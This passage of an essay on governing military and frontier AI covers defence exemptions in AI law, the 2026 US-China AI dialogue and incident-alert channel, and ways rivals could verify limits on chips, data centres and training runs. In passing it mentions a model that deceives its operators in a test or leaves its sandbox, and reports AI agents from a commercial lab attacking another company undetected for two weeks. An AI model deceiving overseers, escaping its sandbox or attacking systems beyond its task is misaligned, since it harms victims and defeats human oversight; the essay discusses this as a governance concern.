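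The United States separates civilian and military AI in a similar way. Its rules for civilian agencies do not apply to national security systems. In June the White House ordered a separate policy for those systems, due within 90 days, that would match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". It also ordered a classified annex.

Governments defend such exemptions with three main arguments. One is secrecy. The AI Act requires developers to document how a high-risk system works and where it fails, and such a document about a missile's guidance would be very useful to an enemy. This justifies keeping the documents from the public, but not from everyone outside the ministry. The Act has a compromise for police and border systems, which authorities register in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see. For weapons, a few inspectors with security clearances could read the documents.

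The legal argument is stronger. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from the organisation's work, so the drafters could not have regulated armies even if they had wanted to. The exemptions are therefore weak evidence of what European governments think of military AI. They do show that governments chose, long before AI, to keep defence away from supranational bodies, and that they have not changed their minds.

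The third argument is that other law already applies. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether each new weapon is lawful, though few publish these reviews. But these rules concern whether a weapon can be used lawfully in war. They provide much less guidance on a model that deceives its operators in a test or leaves its sandbox in peacetime.

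The main argument against the exemptions is that the systems whose failure would do the most harm get the least outside scrutiny. The EU's AI Act requires an insurer that uses AI to price health cover to meet rules on records, testing and human oversight, but it places no such duty on an army that uses AI to choose artillery targets.

An army can be stricter with itself than an outside regulator would be. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, which is more than many civilian rules demand. But an army that checks itself can also relax the checks under pressure. Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" can waive testing requirements that are not in a statute, and in May 2025 he ordered the Pentagon's office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half. According to the introduction to Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz's analysis for the Council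 on Foreign Relations, the June memorandum makes the chain of command, not external regulators, accountable for military AI. That chain of command is also under orders to move fast. This is the weakness of the exemptions when states compete, because they remove outside inspectors, who would have no rival to beat, from the systems under the most competitive pressure.

Congress still provides some outside oversight. It now requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver under the directive and, until 2029, to report each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

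### Whether states agree only when it is cheap

A sceptic would say that states readily promise human control when doing so loses them no advantage. The nuclear pledge fits this view. A leader who handed the launch decision to a machine would gain little and lose much personal power. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union feared that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could respond, but even then it decided against a fully automatic system. Instead it built Perimeter, which left the last decision to officers in a bunker. A state that does not want to automate the decision has no reason to break a promise not to, so Washington and Beijing could make the pledge without inspections.

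Autonomous weapons are different because armies expect to gain from them. A drone that chooses its own targets keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. The Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare began with $225 million, and for fiscal 2027 the administration requested about $54 billion for it, according to CSIS. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published eleven days after the Geneva conference, reported on the next steps towards a command built around such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have also said that they may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if their competitors do. This security dilemma makes a ban risky for any state that doubts its rivals would keep to it.

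The consensus rule alone does not explain the difference. In 1995, states meeting under the same convention and the same rule banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, the strongest military power among them, had renounced such lasers a few weeks earlier, and the ban let armies keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs.

The sceptic's view does not easily explain the timing of agreements, though. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the press predicted that they would announce a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. They took another year to make one, although it would have demanded no more of them in 2023 than in 2024. Russia has not joined it. States seem able to agree when a pledge demands little of them, but politics decides whether and when they do. The REAIM summits fit this pattern, since their principles were also non-binding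 in 2026 and the United States still stayed out.

States may instead agree when they share a fear, which would explain both main cases equally well, since everyone fears an accidental nuclear war more than a drone that attacks the wrong lorry. The nuclear pledge required states to give up little and addressed a terrifying danger, while limits on autonomous weapons would require them to give up more to address a danger that seems smaller. The two cases therefore can't show whether the sacrifice or the fear explains the difference. Older treaties suggest that fear can sometimes outweigh the sacrifice. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including many they had recently deployed, and allowed inspectors to watch.

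AI in nuclear early warning would be a better test of the two explanations. Software that detects a launch a minute sooner gives a leader another minute to decide, so a state that kept people in charge of each step would give up a useful advantage. But a false alarm could kill as many people as an automated launch. If shared fear matters more, Washington and Beijing should be able to extend their pledge of human control from the launch decision to the warnings that inform it, as three Western powers promised to do in 2022. If the lost military advantage matters more, they will keep reaffirming their Lima pledge without extending it.

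## Agreements between rivals on advanced AI, and how they could be checked

Since 2023 governments have also tried to reach agreements on frontier AI itself, which companies build mostly for civilian customers. At Bletchley Park in England that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to work together on the risks but did not agree on any limits or checks. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President J.D. Vance told the delegates that he had not come to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity", as Dodge and Hochberg recount. The British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and weak on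 national security.

### Six attempts in ten weeks

Governments, companies and the UN made six further attempts between late September and the end of November 2026.

| Attempt | What it would do | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council session, 23 September | Speakers proposed a ban, mutual checks and shared alerts | Speeches only |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | Shares information | Agreed, but with no public rules for its use |
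| Paris Call, 9 November | Shares information, with some outside testing | Six countries and ten companies have signed |
| Shenzhen "guardrails", 19 November | States a principle | No published details |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | Asks for a framework to manage risks, with independent oversight | No text |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | States a principle, and proposes disclosure and independent checks | A British plan for 2027 |

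None of these restricts what anyone may develop, though the kind of framework Guterres wants could if governments wrote limits into it.

The most ambitious proposals came from the Security Council session. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Roytburg adds that only a few well-funded companies, one of which Amodei runs, could easily satisfy extensive testing and verification requirements.

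France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reports that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call may help the companies that signed it warn one another, but it gives the US and Chinese governments no new information about each other.

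António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera. That is a short time, given that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than ten years without producing a treaty. A week after his call, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham's office said it would use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 decides by consensus, so Washington and Beijing would both have to accept any obligations.

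### A channel without a threshold

The two main rivals, the United States and China, have one agreement on frontier AI with some practical content. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

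Both governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, but they gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

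The vagueness about how to use the channel matters more. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert. Two months later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face. Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might well have taken it for an American operation. Washington could have told Beijing it was an accident, but only after OpenAI understood what was happening and reported it, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand it for two weeks. The speed of a channel between governments therefore depends on how quickly the company responsible detects the incident, unless the victim's government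 calls first.

Crisis communication between rivals depends on each side answering the other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two armed forces have promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it is not yet finished.

Another reason for states to stay silent is that a warning may prompt the rival to speed up, as in Ding's model. Alerts are easiest to send about incidents the rival will notice anyway. These include the break-ins most likely to start a crisis, so the channel could be useful even if both governments hide everything else.

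### What Trump rejects and what his officials propose

Two days after Bessent announced his proposal, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg saw this contrast as an early sign that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy. Bessent's own statements were also mixed. Earlier in September, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

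In a speech on 10 November he proposed more than alerts. He expected the two governments to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", though he had "no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his remarks.

Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump warned again that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Nobody has explained what these guardrails are, apart from the spoken understanding on military decisions. The disputes over AI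 chips and export controls stayed unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

Before the September summit between Trump and Xi, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted "little agreement" in *AI Safety*. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. After the summit, Sarah Kreps told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI for competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that others saw more value in the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Asia Times (2026) reports the view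 among Chinese commentators that Washington asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

Trump's position and his officials' proposals to China are closer than the rhetoric suggests. He objects to rules that would slow American companies, and so far his officials have proposed only sharing information, which would not slow them. He also objects mainly to global rules, while the dialogue is between two governments. The phrase "joint guardrails" is harder to reconcile with his position, but until a text is published, it could mean no more than the alert channel.

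### How much certainty a state needs

The fourth premise of the argument about rivalry is that no state can be sure a rival will hold back. A stronger version, common in policy debates, is that nobody can verify restraint in AI at all. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, and even imperfect verification can change a state's decision.

In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, with a disaster worth −4, a state does best to pause if it thinks its rival is more than 63 per cent likely to pause. Suppose it initially puts that likelihood at 50 per cent, and inspectors would catch a racing rival half the time. If they find nothing, its estimate rises to 67 per cent, which is enough for it to pause. With a disaster worth −3, the threshold is 81 per cent, and inspectors would have to catch a racing rival about three quarters of the time. These calculations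 assume that inspectors raise no false alarms and find the cheating soon enough for the other state to respond. The value of inspections therefore depends on which kinds of cheating they could catch, and how often.

| What to monitor | How inspectors could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register advanced chips at the factory and count them at their destination | Smuggled chips, and computing power rented abroad |
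| Data centres | Compare satellite pictures with a list of declared sites | What the computers are doing, and small or underground sites |
| Power use | Read grid records and look for waste heat | Sites that use no more power than a factory |
| Training runs | Examine chip records and repeat parts of a run | Runs on undeclared chips, and improvements made after training |
| Staff | Interview employees, protect informants and watch what specialists publish | Small, loyal teams in secret programmes |

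Chips are the most promising of these because so few companies can make the best ones, but some still get past export controls. Dodge and Hochberg cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, in which at least eleven organisations sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If the secret laboratory in Shenzhen succeeds in making its own chip-printing machines, foreign inspectors will also lose the ability to monitor chip production at the factory.

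Large AI data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power. The H100, a common Nvidia chip, uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site with 5,000 needs about 7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

Better algorithms make small sites more dangerous over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years and use less than 18 megawatts. An agreement that capped the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the cap, and its inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*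 therefore includes a ban on dangerous research as well as limits on training. The research ban is much harder to check, because people can develop better algorithms on a whiteboard.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check a declared training run. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. This could show that the declared chips did the declared work, but not what other chips were doing.

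A finished model is easier to hide than its training run, because its weights fit on a few hard drives. A company can use an unreleased model internally for months, and its staff may be the only people who know. But if staff stop publishing, that can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

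Rivals could check compliance with limits on very large training runs, at least while those runs need tens of thousands of scarce chips, but they mostly could not do the same for research or hidden models. No available method would make a state sure that its rival was complying.

### Inspectors who see too much

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspections of AI can fail both because they reveal too little and because they reveal too much.

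Outsiders can recognise nuclear facilities, but they can learn very little about AI by looking at a data centre from a distance. Inspectors would have to examine the models, the data and the work in progress. Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche, whereas AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so these inspectors would also learn commercial secrets and military plans, perhaps enough to copy a model or find its weaknesses. Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would therefore reveal too much to be safe, a problem that Vaynman and Volpe call an arms control "dead zone".

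Biological weapons show how hard it can be to check an agreement when the same equipment has civilian and military uses. A vat that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the 1972 convention that bans such weapons created no inspectorate. It did not stop the Soviet programme behind the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon broke down in disputes over access. Diplomats then spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger business secrets and work on biological defence.

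American and Soviet negotiators handled the same problem better in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had to give up the SS-20 but could keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that looked similar from outside. Both came from a plant at Votkinsk. American inspectors lived near the plant, watched its gate and scanned containers large enough to hold an SS-20, without having to enter the production floor. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of fielding a banned missile.

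An AI equivalent of the gate would report how much computing a site had done, or whether a run had exceeded a limit, without exposing the model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses building such checks into the hardware. Each side would have to trust the device, though, and many in China already suspect that American chips contain backdoors. A forbidden kind of training is also much harder to recognise than a missile.

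Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to tell from civilian ones, using distinct hardware, special safety protocols or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved products and could shut others out of valuable markets.

Marking military AI systems would help with weapons, because the marks could reassure a rival that unmarked systems are not military. It would do less to prevent loss of control. The agents in July came from a commercial laboratory, and a company could build superintelligence on civilian hardware without breaking any rule about military markings. A state could also put an unmarked civilian model to military use in an emergency, much as armies requisition civilian lorries.

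### Trading knowledge for restraint

A state that is behind in a technology race has little reason to accept limits that preserve the leader's advantage. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one line of technology and the leader shares its discoveries in others. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries with civilian nuclear power.

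In their model, two states do research over many periods. Progress depends partly on chance, and each state's knowledge accumulates. Small advances bring immediate benefits, but some new technologies turn out to harm both states when either first uses them. The first state to reach a major milestone, such as transformative AI, gains a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In each period, the leader can share some of what it knows.

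If small advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will agree not to compete. If small advances and the final prize are both valuable, the two sides will agree only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. An example with invented numbers, simpler than the model, shows why. Suppose the prize is worth 10. A laggard that races gains 0.5 from small advances, plus 10 times its chance of winning the prize. Accidents in the race lower the leader's payoff by 1. Under the pact, the leader is sure of the prize and shares a fixed package of knowledge, which raises the laggard's payoff by 3 and lowers the leader's by 2.

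| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: race or pact | Leader: race or pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 or 3 | 8.5 or 8 | The leader refuses |
| 20% | 2.5 or 3 | 7 or 8 | Both accept |
| 40% | 4.5 or 3 | 5 or 8 | The laggard refuses |

A state far behind in AI cannot force the leader to share its knowledge, and one close behind would rather try to win the race. The leader could offer the close rival more knowledge, but this would also make that rival more dangerous if it later broke the agreement.

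Stafford and Trager explain why money would not work as well as shared knowledge. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because it receives technology that the leader has already tested.

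The pact can survive imperfect monitoring by either side because a leader that hides its discoveries from the laggard usually has to keep them out of its products too, and so gives up the profit. Losing that profit matters to a company, but less to a state that wants a secret advantage.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build the bomb, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason for restraint in countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they grant that alliances with nuclear powers also kept down the number of nuclear-armed states.

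Dodge and Hochberg note that technology and trained people from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. But India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its case is better evidence against sharing technology without inspections than against the treaty's bargain.

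A similar pact between the United States and China would need a line of AI research that China could visibly give up and that American help would not advance. Nuclear power and bomb programmes overlap, but inspectors can monitor uranium enrichment. Nobody has found an equally clear boundary between useful AI and superintelligence. American policy also conflicts with offering such help, since the White House wants to stop China from copying American models. China already learns much from published research and from training on the output of American systems, so the United States has less to offer than the leading state in the theoretical model would. Methods for keeping AI under control, which Rendall and colleagues want states to share, may be the easiest place to start.

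### Who would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to break any AI treaty while American courts enforce it at home. They also think AI is too hard to count for verification to work. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this second argument.) Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access.

Their remedy is hard to reconcile with their objection. To deny China advanced chips, Washington has to know where those chips go, and enforcing a treaty that limited large training runs would require much of the same information. They are right that current enforcement is poor, but better tracking would help both policies.

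Their historical examples also concern two separate problems. They acknowledge that Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles were known at the time. The other powers lacked the will to respond, which better inspections could not have changed. Soviet biologists hid their weapons programme, and the convention it violated gave nobody the right to inspect. An AI agreement could fail in either way, so a government that wants one needs a plan for how it will respond to any violation it detects.

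Beijing has reasons to doubt American compliance too. Courts can't enforce an agreement against violations they don't know about, and they rarely learn of secret programmes. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small plant capable of making germs and had copied a Soviet germ bomb for testing. The government said the work was defensive and therefore legal. That may have been true, but no inspector could confirm it, and American officials would not have accepted the same assurance from China about a similar plant.

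Amodei proposes that rivals who distrust each other start small, with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This would be among the hardest agreements to check because, like the Biological Weapons Convention, it would have no inspectors, and software leaves few traces. States might still comply because they expect little benefit from breaking the ban, but they would learn nothing about verification from it.

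A better model is a 1988 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Each could see the other's launches by satellite and so check whether the notices were accurate. The United States and China could declare their largest data centres and give notice of training runs above an agreed size. Each could compare the other's declarations with satellite pictures and its own estimates of chip supplies. Neither would have to slow its AI development, and if the declarations kept proving accurate, the two countries could draw on that record when negotiating a later limit.

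Dodge and Hochberg could reply that China would declare its visible sites honestly and hide the one that mattered. No small step can rule that out. But the hidden site would need chips, power and people not accounted for in the declarations, so intelligence agencies would have fewer places to search.

Time is a more serious difficulty. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, but American inspectors didn't begin monitoring the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk until 1988. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the United States and China cannot take 25 years to move from a hotline to on-site inspections. Trump and Xi could start at the G20 summit in Miami in December by publishing which incidents require an alert.
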